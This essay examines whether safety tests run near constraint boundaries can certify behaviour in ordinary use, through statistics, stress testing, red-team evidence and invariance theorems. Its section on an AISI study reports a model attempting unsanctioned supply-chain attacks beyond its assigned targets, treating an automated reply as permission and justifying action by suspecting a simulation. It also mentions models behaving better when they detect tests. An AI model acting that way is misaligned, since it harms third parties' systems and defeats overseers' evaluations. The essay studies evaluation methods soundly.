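# Whether safety tests near constraint boundaries can certify behaviour elsewhere

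## What is being tested and what a certificate claims

A safety evaluation is a set of trials that checks whether a system stays within limits it must not cross. A car with automatic brakes must not hit the vehicle ahead, and a language model must not give out working instructions for a weapon. Evaluators often run most of their trials close to such limits, where they expect failures to be easiest to provoke, and few in the ordinary conditions where the system will spend most of its time. If the system passes, people tend to conclude that it will also stay within the limits in ordinary conditions. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on exactly what they claim and on assumptions that the trials alone cannot supply. Some of the confusion arises because engineers, statisticians and machine-learning researchers use "boundary" and "certify" for different things.

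### The safety margin

Calling a test "near" a limit requires a measure of distance. The safety margin, g(x), measures how far the system is from violating its requirement when the input or state is x. The margin is positive when the system meets the requirement, and zero or negative when it doesn't. For a bridge, x might be the load and the quality of the steel, and g(x) the strength left over under that load.

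Structural engineers call this number the limit-state function, g(x). *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) uses it to split all possible inputs into a safe domain, where g(x) > 0, and a failure domain, where g(x) ≤ 0. In control theory, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use a similar "target function" in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*. It is usually the signed distance to the set of failures, but they count a value of exactly zero as safe.

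For systems that move, the margin has to cover a period of time. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews methods that observe only a system's inputs and outputs. For collision avoidance, the usual margin is the miss distance, the gap at the moment of closest approach. One of the survey's examples is a rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Either separation is enough, so the margin at any moment is the larger of the horizontal distance minus 500 feet and the vertical distance minus 100 feet. Two aircraft at the same height and 600 feet apart have a margin of 100 feet. The margin of the whole flight is the smallest margin at any moment.

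That calculation gives a foot of height the same weight as a foot of horizontal distance, though a pilot might not. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large numerical values can dominate such a margin, and that rescaling them requires knowing their range. Closeness to a limit therefore depends partly on the units chosen, so two teams that scale their variables differently can disagree about which tests were close.

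A system with several requirements violates its specification as soon as it violates one of them, so its overall margin is the smallest of the separate margins. Evaluators who check each requirement alone can underestimate how often the system fails. If it violates one requirement on 1% of inputs and another on a different 1%, it fails on 2%. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* (Pál and Makai, 2002) studies computer codes that simulate plants such as nuclear reactors, and concludes that testing interdependent outputs separately may lead to false decisions about safety.

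### Three boundaries

The operating domain is the set of inputs and conditions for which the makers intend the system to work. In driving, the standard term is operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, lists environment, geography and time of day among the conditions that may delimit it. In automated valet parking, where an empty car finds its own space, the perimeter of the car park is an edge of the domain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits such cars to 30 km/h and has separate rules for behaviour at the edge of the domain. If a brief positioning error makes a car seem to have left the domain, it may continue once the system confirms that it is still inside. A car that drives out past the barrier has left its operating domain, though it may not be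 in any danger.

The constraint boundary is the set of states where the safety margin is exactly zero. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (2026) calls it the limit-state surface, the term structural engineers use. In the car park, it includes the case in which the car stops with its bumper just touching a pillar. The pillar may stand in the middle of the building, far from the edge of the operating domain. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) also distinguish the constraint boundary from the domain's boundary in *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling*. They point out that the boundary of the domain in which a maker claims a car is safe need not consist of collisions, so tests there differ from "corner cases".

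A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, has its own boundary where its answer changes. For example, if a detector gives every camera image a score between 0 and 1 and reports a pedestrian above 0.5, its decision boundary consists of the images that score exactly 0.5. A coat on a hook may score 0.49 and be harmless, while a child in front of the car could score 0.02, far from the decision boundary, and the car would not brake. A search among scores close to 0.5 will find uncertain cases but miss the images that the detector confidently misclassifies.

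Evaluators can also know more about some of these boundaries than others. The makers set the edge of the operating domain in advance, and anyone with access to a classifier can compute its score for a given image. But the constraint boundary depends on how the whole system behaves, and evaluators usually have to find it by trial. When they report tests near the limit, they mean tests near the part of the constraint boundary they already know about. For the same reason, they are partly guessing which permitted states lie in the interior, far from the constraint boundary.

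### Two kinds of certificate

"Certify" can mean two things. A worst-case certificate is a proof that every input in a stated set is safe, meaning g(x) > 0 for all x in the set. A statistical certificate is an upper bound on the failure rate under a named distribution of inputs, at a stated level of confidence.

Wang and colleagues use "certificate" in the worst-case sense, to mean a function whose properties amount to a formal proof of safety. They add that the name implies nothing about how easy those properties are to check. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) constructs a "probabilistic certificate" from N sampled runs of a system. With a certain confidence, the certificate will remain valid for a new run with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small number that the user picks. Both uses are respectable, but a reader cannot tell from the word "certified" alone which one the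 writer means.

One failing input refutes a worst-case certificate for any set that contains it, but even a million passes do not establish one unless they include every input in the set or a further assumption accounts for the untested inputs. A statistical certificate can be true of a system with a known fault if the fault is rare enough in the named distribution, and it stops applying when that distribution changes. Corso and colleagues define the failure probability as the expected share of failures under a model of disturbances, such as the behaviour of other drivers. Engineers build this model from data or expert judgement, and if it is wrong, the failure probability is wrong too. A worst-case certificate needs no such model as long as the system stays inside the set that the proof covers.

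Worst-case claims are hard to establish, which is why so many evaluators settle for statistical ones. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a workshop supported by the US National Science Foundation, notes that testing gives no formal guarantee. Formal verification, a mathematical proof about a model of the system, does give one, but it scales badly and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning. Exhaustive testing is rarely possible either. Weng and colleagues consider dividing the domain into small cells and running one trial in each, which takes about |Φ|/(2δ)^n trials for a domain of size |Φ|, cells of half-width δ and n dimensions. With sides of length 1 and δ = 0.05, that is ten trials in one dimension and a million in six.

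For a long time, nuclear engineers analysed one deliberately unfavourable situation and argued that, if it was safe, every real situation must be safe too. Pál and Makai call this conservatism and raise two objections. In a nonlinear process it is often impossible to tell beforehand which of two situations is worse, and two approximations that are each cautious alone may not be cautious in combination. The alternative, "best estimate" analysis, replaces the worst-case claim with a statistical one. It simulates realistic conditions with uncertain inputs and requires the key quantities to stay within their limits with a probability of, typically, 95% or more. Inferring from stress tests that ordinary use is safe relies on the same reasoning as conservatism, and the same objections apply.

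### What a clean record proves

The simplest statistical certificate comes from a series of tests without a single failure. Suppose that the system fails with an unknown probability p on inputs from some distribution. It passes one random test with probability 1 − p, and N independent tests with probability (1 − p)^N. The evaluator picks a small number β, the risk of error that she accepts; β = 0.05 corresponds to 95% confidence. Any failure rate for which (1 − p)^N is below β would have made the clean record a less than one-in-twenty event, and she rules it out. The rates that remain satisfy (1 − p)^N ≥ β, which rearranges to

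p ≤ 1 − β^(1/N).

For large N, the right-hand side is close to −ln β / N. Since −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3, the bound at 95% confidence is about 3/N.

Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, for series of more than 30 patients. A hundred operations without complications are compatible with a complication rate of 3%. The standard maximum-likelihood estimate after N trials with no failures is a rate of zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning against this naive estimate to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and notes the same difficulty in reliability engineering, where records without failures are common.

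Turned round, the formula gives the number of tests that an evaluator needs. To bound the failure rate at ε with confidence 1 − β she needs

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

clean tests. For a rate of 0.1% and 99% confidence this comes to 4,603, the figure that Weng and colleagues give for simulated driving scenarios. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula. Extra confidence is fairly cheap, since the same rate at 95% takes 2,995 tests. Small rates are expensive: 0.01% at 99% confidence takes 46,050.

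A single failure increases the number of test runs needed. Pál and Makai calculate this number with a Bayesian method that treats every possible pass rate as equally likely before the first test. To be 95% sure that at least 99% of outputs are acceptable, they need 297 runs if all of them pass, 472 if one fails and 626 if two fail. Their method gives a probability that the system is good enough. The bound above means something slightly different, which is that an evaluator who always uses that procedure will seldom state a false bound.

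The derivation used three premises, and each can fail in practice. The tests must come from the distribution that the certificate names. They must also be independent, which rules out some ways of inflating N. A simulated drive of a thousand time steps is one test, because each step depends on the one before; the guarantee that Weng and colleagues prove counts only the independently drawn starting states. Finally, the system must not pass just because it was adjusted to the test. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers the realistic case where developers have already adjusted their system so that it will pass. If they adjusted it on the same inputs that the evaluator then uses, passing them all is weak evidence of how the system will handle new ones.

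The bound does not depend on the margin g(x), so a car that stops with a centimetre to spare counts the same as one that stops with 40 metres to spare. To draw a stronger conclusion from large margins, an evaluator has to assume something about how the margin varies between the points she tested.

### A braking system as an example

The difference between the states tested and the states met in use is easy to calculate in an invented example. An automatic braking system has to slow a car behind a slower one. The only input, x, is the starting gap between the cars, and the operating domain runs from 10 to 100 m. The safety margin g(x) is the starting gap minus how much the gap shrinks before the cars' speeds match, so a margin of zero means contact.

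Short gaps leave the least room for error, so the evaluators concentrate their tests there. Of 1,000 tests, 900 start at gaps between 10 and 20 m. The other 100 start at gaps chosen uniformly at random between 20 and 100 m. On the road, drivers switch the system on at gaps spread evenly between 30 and 80 m.

The system's only fault occurs between 52.0 and 52.5 m, where it switches sensors, loses track of the car ahead and does not brake in time. This band covers half a metre of the 50 m in use, so the system fails in 1% of real use. The band is more than 40 m from either edge of the operating domain, and the results at 10 or 20 m give no sign of the fault.

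None of the 900 short-range tests can reach the fault, and each of the 100 random tests hits it with probability 0.5/80, or 0.00625. The probability that all 1,000 tests miss the fault, and the system passes every one, is therefore 0.99375^100, or about 53%. If the evaluators had drawn all 1,000 starting gaps from real use, each test would have missed the fault with probability 0.99, and the probability of all of them missing it would have been 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

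Suppose the system passes all 1,000 tests. The rule of three then gives a failure rate of at most 0.3% at 95% confidence, which is less than a third of the true rate on the road. The bound is valid for a population of gaps with the same mixture as the tests, nine in ten of them short, where the system fails only 0.06% of the time. Statisticians can correct for part of this mismatch by reweighting the tests, but reweighting can't reveal a fault that no test triggered.

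The failure rate also applies only to one pattern of use. For traffic that keeps gaps between 50 and 55 m, the same half-metre range in which the software is faulty would cause a failure in one approach out of ten. A worst-case certificate for the whole range from 10 to 100 m would be false, and a single test at 52.2 m would disprove it.

The budget was large enough to find the fault. Running 478 random tests between 20 and 100 m would have given the evaluators a 95% chance of triggering it and left 522 tests for the short gaps.

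## Stress testing near the limits

The evaluators in the braking example ran nine in ten of their tests at short gaps because they expected the system to fail there if it failed anywhere. Testers in many fields also concentrate their tests where they think failure is most likely, though their reasons for thinking so differ.

### Why tests gather at the limits

Software testers call the practice boundary-value testing. Suppose a program should accept applicants aged 18 to 65. The tester tries 17, 18, 65 and 66, because a programmer who writes "over 18" where the rule is "18 or over" creates a fault that affects only applicants aged exactly 18. A test with an applicant aged 40 would miss it. The tester usually also tries one age in the middle to represent the rest, assuming the program handles every age between the limits with the same code. If someone has added a special rule for applicants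 aged 40, that assumption is false and the tests will probably miss the rule. The tester can check for such rules by reading the code.

Like the error at 18, the fault in the braking system occurs where the software changes from one rule to another. A tester who had read the design documents would know that the system switches sensors at about 52 m, and would try gaps on both sides of that distance. But the requirement covers only contact between the cars, so evaluators who see only inputs and outputs have no reason to treat 52 m as an edge.

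Engineers look for corner cases, in which several conditions are extreme at once, such as the heaviest load on the coldest day with the most worn brake pads. Ten conditions with two extremes each have 1,024 corners, and twenty have more than a million, so engineers generally test a selection. They assume that the worst performance occurs at a corner, and Pál and Makai's objection to conservatism applies to that assumption.

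Most kilometres of driving are uneventful, so testers pick out critical scenarios, such as a car that cuts in sharply or a child who runs out from behind a van. They do this partly to reduce the number of runs they need. Corso and colleagues note that safety validation often takes place late in development, when failures can be extremely rare and random search is inefficient or even intractable. If a car fails in one ordinary run in 100,000 but in one critical scenario in 100, testers need 100,000 ordinary runs on average to see a failure, compared with 100 critical ones. That efficiency is a good reason to test critical scenarios when the aim is to find and repair faults, but it isn't evidence that the uneventful kilometres are safe.

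### Automated falsification

Falsification is the search for an input that makes a system violate its requirement. Testers can do it by hand, but for systems that move they usually use a program to search in simulation.

The program first chooses values for the disturbances, which are everything in the surroundings that can vary. For a car following another car, these might be the acceleration of the car ahead and the error in the distance sensor at every tenth of a second, so a ten-second run needs 200 numbers. The simulator plays out the run, and the program scores it by the smallest safety margin the car reached. It then changes the disturbances and runs the simulation again, favouring changes that lowered the score. If the first run came within 12 m of contact and slightly harder braking by the car ahead reduced that to 9 m, the program makes the car ahead brake even harder. It stops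 when a run reaches a margin of zero or below, or when it has used up its allotted computation.

The margin matters because a plain pass or fail would not guide the search until it happened to hit a failure. But the margin is the smallest of many values, so it can change abruptly when a different moment or requirement becomes the tightest, which makes it harder to follow. Corso and colleagues describe several remedies, including smooth approximations of the score and a method that scores each variable separately and decides in each round which one to pursue.

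A more basic problem is that the program can follow its own rule correctly and still move further from the fault in the invented braking system with every step. Suppose that outside the faulty band, the margin shrinks steadily as the starting gap gets shorter. A search that begins at 40 m finds smaller and smaller margins at 35 m and 30 m and ends at 10 m, where the system still passes, far from the fault at 52 m. Starting at 70 m would help only if a step happened to land inside the half-metre band, because the margins on either side are unaffected by the fault.

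Testers can add a term to the score that rewards the program for trying regions it has not visited. The program then does some runs at long gaps, which leaves fewer runs for places where the margin is small. This search is a compromise between following the margin and sampling at random, and only the random part helps find a narrow fault with no warning signs around it.

### Adaptive stress testing

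A search that cares only about the margin can return failures that nobody will ever meet, such as a run in which the car ahead brakes as hard as physics allows while every sensor reading errs in the most harmful direction. Corso and colleagues therefore separate falsification from most-likely failure analysis, which looks for the failing run with the highest probability:

maximise p(x) over all disturbance sequences x that end in a failure.

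Here p(x) is the probability of x under the engineers' model of disturbances. The search needs a score that works both before and after it finds a failure. One option in the survey uses the margin for runs that pass and −p(x) for runs that fail, so that the search first looks for a failure and then for a more likely one. Another scores every run by its margin minus λ·p(x), where the user chooses λ to set how much likelihood counts.

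Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable failure using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise its reward. At each time step the program picks a disturbance and receives the logarithm of that disturbance's probability as its reward. A run that ends without a failure incurs a penalty that grows with the remaining margin. The probabilities of independent disturbances multiply, so their logarithms add, and the failing run with the highest total reward is therefore also the most probable.

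Suppose that in any second the driver ahead brakes gently with probability 0.1 and hard with probability 0.001. One collision follows two seconds of hard braking, with probability 0.001², or one in a million. Another follows five seconds of gentle braking, with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. In base-10 logarithms the rewards add up to −6 and −5, so the program ranks the gentle sequence higher. A search on the margin alone might well have stopped at the hard one.

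Engineers can use the most likely failure to decide what to repair first, but its probability is only part of the total probability of failure. Suppose the most likely sequence of events ending in a collision has a probability of one in 100,000, and a thousand other such sequences each have a probability of one in a million. Together, the others contribute one in a thousand, a hundred times as much as the most likely sequence. Estimating a failure rate from search results requires a separate correction for how the search selected its tests.

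Knowing how likely each gap is would help the program a little in testing the braking system. Drivers switch the system on only at gaps between 30 and 80 m, so the program would stop wasting runs at 10 m. But all gaps in that range are equally likely, so the program would still have to choose among them by margin alone, which would lead it to 30 m.

### What a failed search is worth

A safety requirement is that some bad event never happens, so one run in which it happens is enough to show a violation. Corso and colleagues contrast this with requirements that something good eventually happens, which no finite run can show to be violated because the good event might still come. When engineers find a failure in simulation, such as a collision, they still have to check that it isn't a simulator error.

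A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because its value depends on whether it would have found a failure had there been one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a single-author preprint on deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output from AI models, gives a formula for it. Let q1 be the probability that one trial provokes a failure in an unsafe system, and q0 the probability that it does so in a safe one. "Safe" here means acceptable, so q0 need not be zero. An unsafe system passes the trial with probability 1 − q1 and a safe one with probability 1 − q0. After a clean trial, the evaluator should multiply the odds that the system is unsafe by (1 − q1)/(1 − q0), and she does so once for every independent trial. Measured in bits, where each bit halves the odds, n clean trials carry

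n · |log2((1 − q1)/(1 − q0))|.

With q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1, the ratio is one ninth, and a single clean trial provides 3.17 bits of evidence. That would lower an evaluator's estimate of the chance that the system is unsafe from 50% to 10%. When the two rates are equal, a clean trial provides no evidence, however high they are. Five clean trials at rates of 0.9 and 0.85 provide 2.92 bits, less than the single trial at 0.9 and 0.1. Kaur concludes that the attack success rate, which testers of language models usually report, is the wrong measure of a test. All of these rates are illustrative, not measured on a real procedure.

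The formula also shows why stress testing is useful. If each prompt on a fixed list provokes harm from an unsafe model with probability 0.1% and from a safe one with probability 0.05%, about 4,400 clean prompts carry as much evidence as one clean 3.17-bit trial. A skilled search can therefore provide as much evidence as thousands of routine tests, provided that it separates unsafe systems from safe ones.

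Evaluators can easily overstate n, the number of independent trials. If an expert sends a model a hundred messages and bases each one on the last reply, the messages aren't independent, so they count as one trial. A falsification program that runs 10,000 simulations in sequence also counts as one trial. A second trial requires restarting it from scratch with a different random seed or operator. Fixed lists can lead to a milder form of this error because their writers tend to produce families of similar prompts. Kaur uses a standard correction, dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, a list of 520 prompts counts as about 153.

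To estimate q1, evaluators need a system they know to be unsafe. For the brakes, they could plant faults in copies of the software and count how often the search finds them. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build reference models with a known dangerous capability, but almost none report how often their tests detect it. The other rate is harder to estimate because it requires a system known to be acceptable. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a clean result is weaker evidence than the formula implies, because the reference model may not have done the same.

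A single failure refutes the claim that a system never fails, but it can count in the system's favour when an evaluator is choosing between two failure rates. Suppose she tests a model on 520 prompts to find out whether it gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts or 0.5%. She should expect about five harmful answers at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower. Seeing only one would give her 2.77 bits of evidence for the lower rate, and seeing none would give her 3.78 bits. If the two rates were instead 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful answer would give her 0.63 bits of evidence for the higher rate, and none would give her 0.38 bits for the lower.

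The number of bits of evidence an evaluator needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. If approving an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and she starts from even odds, she should approve the system only when the odds that it is unsafe have fallen to 1 to 100, which takes 6.64 bits.

In the braking example, "unsafe" can mean a system with the half-metre fault and "safe" one without it, so q0 is zero. For the 900 tests at short gaps, q1 is also zero, so they provide no information about the fault. For each of the other 100 tests, q1 is 0.00625, which gives 0.009 bits per test and about 0.9 bits in total. An evaluator who began at even odds would still see a 35% chance that the fault was present after 1,000 clean tests. To reach 6.64 bits, she would need 735 tests spread over the gaps from 20 to 100 m.

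The short-range tests do provide evidence about faults at short range. If they are spread evenly between 10 and 20 m, each would hit a half-metre fault in that range with probability 0.05, so 900 clean results would give 67 bits of evidence against such a fault. The evaluators have nearly ruled out a fault of that size at short range, but they have learnt almost nothing about the range where drivers use the system.

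Tests of language models can be just as lopsided. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, with 9,089 queries from real users. On a similarity measure based on word frequencies, the test prompts scored 0.18 among themselves and 0.057 against the real queries, and a measure based on meaning gave nearly the same result. The real queries were ordinary, so the test prompts may still resemble what attackers send. But unless something links the tests to real use, a test with no failures sets no upper limit on the failure rate in use, because the failures could all lie among inputs that are common in use but rarely tested.

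### A rate under stress

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published a stress test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had examined before the model's public release. In several earlier cybersecurity evaluations, AI systems had attacked real targets that their instructions did not cover. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) simulated such evaluations without access to real systems and counted how often a model went beyond its assigned targets. The most severe stage they counted was an attempted supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people's systems depend on.

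Astra reached that stage in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The still older GPT-5.5 never reached it. These figures cover only the most severe stage, so Astra acted outside its assigned targets in at least 29.2% of runs.

These runs refute the claim that Astra stays within its instructions. They do not show how often it breaks them in ordinary use, because AISI chose conditions to bring the behaviour out. The tasks were difficult, earlier attempts at them had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. A language model wrote the scenarios from a prompt describing situations likely to elicit the behaviour. AISI also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the separate programs that OpenAI uses to block such activity, to measure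 what the model attempts when nothing intervenes (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Souly and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have stopped much of what they saw. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers a later test of hacking ability, AISI likewise warned that results without safeguards do not reflect performance in public deployment.

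In situations like the simulated ones, the rate of completed attacks in real use is roughly the product of three probabilities: that the situation arises, that the model then attempts an attack, and that the safeguards fail to stop it. AISI estimated the probability of an attempt. If one real task in 10,000 were like the simulated ones and the classifiers missed one attempt in ten, the product would be about three in a million. Those two inputs are invented, and changing either by a factor of ten would change the result by the same factor. Attacks in situations that nobody simulated would add to this rate.

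Even the probability of an attempt depended heavily on details of the set-up. In the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most in early trials, it reached the most severe stage in 26 out of 50 runs. When the researchers added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the count fell to 4 out of 49. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked the operator for permission at least once in 82% of runs. A human operator could have refused, but Astra always got the same automated reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs, it treated that reply as permission.

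Other features of the test mean the measured rates could be too low or too high. Some runs used up their budget while the model was still at an earlier stage, so longer runs might have produced higher rates. But Astra often reasoned that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes used this to justify going ahead. Souly and colleagues think this may have contributed to some of the behaviour, but they do not assume that the model's stated reasons are its real ones. In one run, it called a string of characters fake for being one character too short, although the length was correct.

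GPT-5.5's clean record is a failed search for which q1 has been roughly measured. If GPT-5.5 had Astra's tendencies, each run would have reached the most severe stage with a probability of about 0.29. Each clean run is therefore about half a bit of evidence against GPT-5.5 having those tendencies, and ten independent clean runs would provide about five bits. The true total is lower than a count of runs would suggest, because repeated runs of one scenario are not fully independent and GPT-5.5 faced a smaller selection of scenarios. All of this evidence concerns how GPT-5.5 behaves when it is stuck on a hacking exercise.

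A test closer to ordinary work put the two newer models in the opposite order. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks, and Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was assessing its own product, and it counted a much wider range of behaviour than AISI did. Still, the two results are compatible, since a model can misbehave less in routine coding and more after it has failed a hard task several times. If OpenAI's count is right, anyone who used the stress test to choose the better-behaved model for routine coding would have chosen the wrong one.

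## When checking the boundary is enough

Nothing in AISI's stress test connected a model's behaviour under stress to its behaviour in ordinary work. Mathematicians have proved such a connection for some systems, showing that correct behaviour at the boundary of a set, or at its corners, guarantees correct behaviour throughout the set. Each proof relies on a property of the whole system, such as continuous motion, that boundary tests cannot confirm.

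### Nagumo's theorem

Suppose a tank must hold between 0 and 10 m of water and the level changes continuously. The level cannot get from 5 m to 11 m without passing through 10 m. If the level never rises at 10 m and never falls at 0 m, a tank that starts within the limits will stay within them. An engineer who has checked both limits does not need to check what happens at 5 m.

Nagumo (1942) proved the general version, that a closed set of states is forward invariant exactly when the motion at every boundary point is tangent to the set or points into it. Forward invariant means that a system that starts anywhere in the set never leaves it. According to the short history in *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), others rediscovered the condition around 1970 and apparently again in the 2000s.

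To use the theorem, engineers usually describe the set by a smooth function h, which is zero or above inside the set and negative outside. Zero counts as inside. If the state x changes at the rate f(x), then h changes at the rate ∇h(x) · f(x), where ∇h is the gradient of h. The set is forward invariant exactly when

∇h(x) · f(x) ≥ 0 at every x where h(x) = 0.

This formula requires two conditions, set out in *Characterizing Safety* (Konda, Ames and Coogan, 2019). Only one motion can be possible from each state, and the gradient of h must not be zero anywhere on the boundary. The paper shows why the gradient condition is needed with the example h(x) = x³, where x falls at a constant rate of 1. The set is all x ≥ 0. At x = 0 the gradient is zero, so the formula gives zero and the check passes, but the state still leaves the set. If the same set is described by h(x) = x, the formula gives −1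 and the check fails.

The boundary in the theorem can be a long way from the constraint boundary. Take a car that is closing on a slower one at w metres per second, with a gap of d metres and brakes that reduce the closing speed by 5 m/s every second. The permitted states are those with a gap above zero. They don't form an invariant set, because a car with a gap of 1 m and a closing speed of 20 m/s is in a permitted state and about to crash. A smaller set does work, at least while the gap is closing:

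h = d − 2 − w²/10 ≥ 0.

Here w²/10 is the distance by which the gap shrinks under full braking, and the 2 m is a reserve. If the car brakes fully on the boundary of this set, d and w²/10 both fall at the rate w, so h stays at zero. The motion is tangent to the set, and the gap is still 2 m when the cars' speeds match.

At a closing speed of 20 m/s, the boundary of this set lies at a gap of 42 m. Tests at gaps of 10 to 20 m include boundary states only for closing speeds between about 9 and 13 m/s. Evaluators who test only short gaps, because those are close to a collision, would therefore skip many of the states they need to check to apply the theorem.

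Some sets that look safe cannot be made invariant. Agrawal and Panagou (2021), in *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions*, consider a car that must keep a gap of at least 1.8 seconds times its speed, with brakes limited to a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, about 2.45 m/s². Ignoring air resistance, full braking reduces the required gap by 1.8 × 2.45, or 4.4 m, every second. If the car is on the boundary and closing faster than 4.4 m/s, the actual gap shrinks faster than the required one, and the car violates the constraint even under full braking. Their method removes such states, and the states that lead to them, until the car can stay within the remaining set using its limited brakes.

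Nagumo's theorem reduces the work but still leaves infinitely many points to check. The boundary of a six-dimensional set has five dimensions, and the condition must hold at every point on it. Engineers check the condition algebraically where they can, and verification algorithms exist for controllers that contain neural networks.

Engineers often impose a condition on the whole set even when they could rely on the boundary condition alone. They require h to change at a rate of at least −α(h(x)), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In the interior h may fall, but the limit on how fast it can fall tightens as h approaches zero, and at zero the condition is the same as Nagumo's. Konda and colleagues point out that a controller that intervenes only on the boundary may act abruptly and be sensitive to model and sensor errors. Ames and colleagues note that if the stronger condition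 also holds outside the set, a car pushed out by noise will return.

### Systems that move in steps

Nagumo's theorem assumes continuous motion. A system that moves in steps can jump over the boundary, so in discrete time Wang and colleagues call a set forward invariant if, from every state in it, the next state is also in the set. Weng and colleagues show that evaluators can skip most of these states if the steps are small. If the system never moves further than s in one step, it can leave the set only from states within s of the boundary.

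The proof uses the straight line from a state inside the set to a next state outside it. This line must cross the boundary. The crossing point is no further from the starting state than the next state is, so the starting state is within s of the boundary.

If the water in the tank rises or falls by at most 0.2 m a minute, only minutes that start below 0.2 m or above 9.8 m can end outside the limits. These levels form the boundary layer, which makes up 4% of the range, and an evaluator can run all her tests there. Weng and colleagues also reduce the number of actions to try. At each state, the evaluator only needs to test the action by other road users that pushes the system closest to leaving its limits, such as the hardest possible braking by the car ahead. This reduction helps only if she knows which action is worst.

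The condition printed in their theorem needs a correction. It limits the probability that the next state falls outside a covering of the boundary layer, meaning a collection of small boxes that together contain the layer. Read literally, it counts an inward step out of the covering as a violation. If the water drops from 9.9 m to 9.7 m and the boxes reach only 0.05 m beyond the layer, the level has left the covering but moved towards safety. The proof is about leaving the set, so the evaluator should count only steps that end outside the set as violations.

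Suppose the layer contains a share q of all the states in the set, and a share r of the layer's states lead out of the set at the next step. No other state can lead out, so the share over the whole set is q × r. If 1% of the tank's layer states lead out, that is 0.04% of all its states. Weng and colleagues use the same limit ε for both shares. A share of at most ε in the layer guarantees a share of at most ε in the whole set, but the reverse is false, since the layer's share in the tank is 25 times the whole set's share.

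This ratio determines how many tests the evaluator saves. To show with 99% confidence that at most 0.1% of all states lead out of the set, she needs 4,603 clean tests spread over the whole set. In the tank's boundary layer, she only has to show that at most 2.5% of states lead out, which takes 182 clean tests.

The saving shrinks as the number of dimensions grows, because a state is in the layer if any one of its quantities is close to a limit. For six quantities that each range from 0 to 10 and change by at most 0.2 per step, the layer contains 22% of the states. For 50 such quantities it contains 87%, so testing only the layer is little better than testing everywhere.

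Showing that few states lead out of the set is also much weaker than showing that none do. If none do, the system stays in the set forever, because each step ends in a state from which the next step is also safe. A failure share of 0.04% describes only one step. A system that took 1,440 steps, one for each minute of a day, from independent and evenly spread states would have a 44% chance of leaving the set.

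Tests in the layer cannot confirm the limit on step size, because the limit must also hold in the states the evaluator skipped. For the tank, the width of the pipes limits the step size. But software can switch from one mode to another in a single step, however far the system is from any physical limit. Wang and colleagues add that engineers should in practice consider what happens between steps, since a tank could overflow for half a minute and be back within its limits by the next reading.

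### When the worst case is at a corner

Boundary checks can also settle questions about fixed inputs, such as the loads on a beam. Let v(x) be a measure of violation, so that the system passes at x if v(x) is zero or below and fails if it is above zero. The measure is convex if, on the straight line between any two inputs, it never exceeds the weighted average of its values at the two ends. Any point x in a box is a weighted average of the box's corners c₁ to cₖ, with weights w₁ to wₖ that add up to 1. For a convex v this gives

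v(x) ≤ w₁v(c₁) + … + wₖv(cₖ) ≤ the largest value at any corner.

If every corner passes, so does every point in the box.

On the range from −1 to 1, the measure x² − 1 is convex. It is zero at both ends and negative between them, so the first system passes throughout. The measure 0.5 − x² is concave. It is −0.5 at both ends but rises to 0.5 at x = 0, and the second system fails at every x between about −0.71 and 0.71. An evaluator who tested only the ends would wrongly choose the second system because its values there are lower.

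Tests at the corners therefore can't provide evidence that the measure is convex, but the physics of the system sometimes can. In an elastic beam, the stress at a given point is a sum of contributions, each proportional to one of the loads, and the absolute value of such a sum is convex. If a tester tries every combination of lowest and highest loads, no combination in between can produce a larger stress at that point. This argument fails if the beam can buckle, and it fails for the invented braking system because the margin drops suddenly at the sensor switch.

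The argument also works under a weaker condition than convexity: every input between two passing inputs also passes. That condition is very nearly what the evaluator hoped to conclude from her tests.

### Four polynomials that settle a whole family

Control engineers often know how a system works but not the exact values of its masses or resistances. They want to know whether it is stable, meaning that every disturbance dies away, for all the values it might have. For a linear system the answer depends on its characteristic polynomial,

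p(s) = a₀ + a₁s + … + aₙsⁿ.

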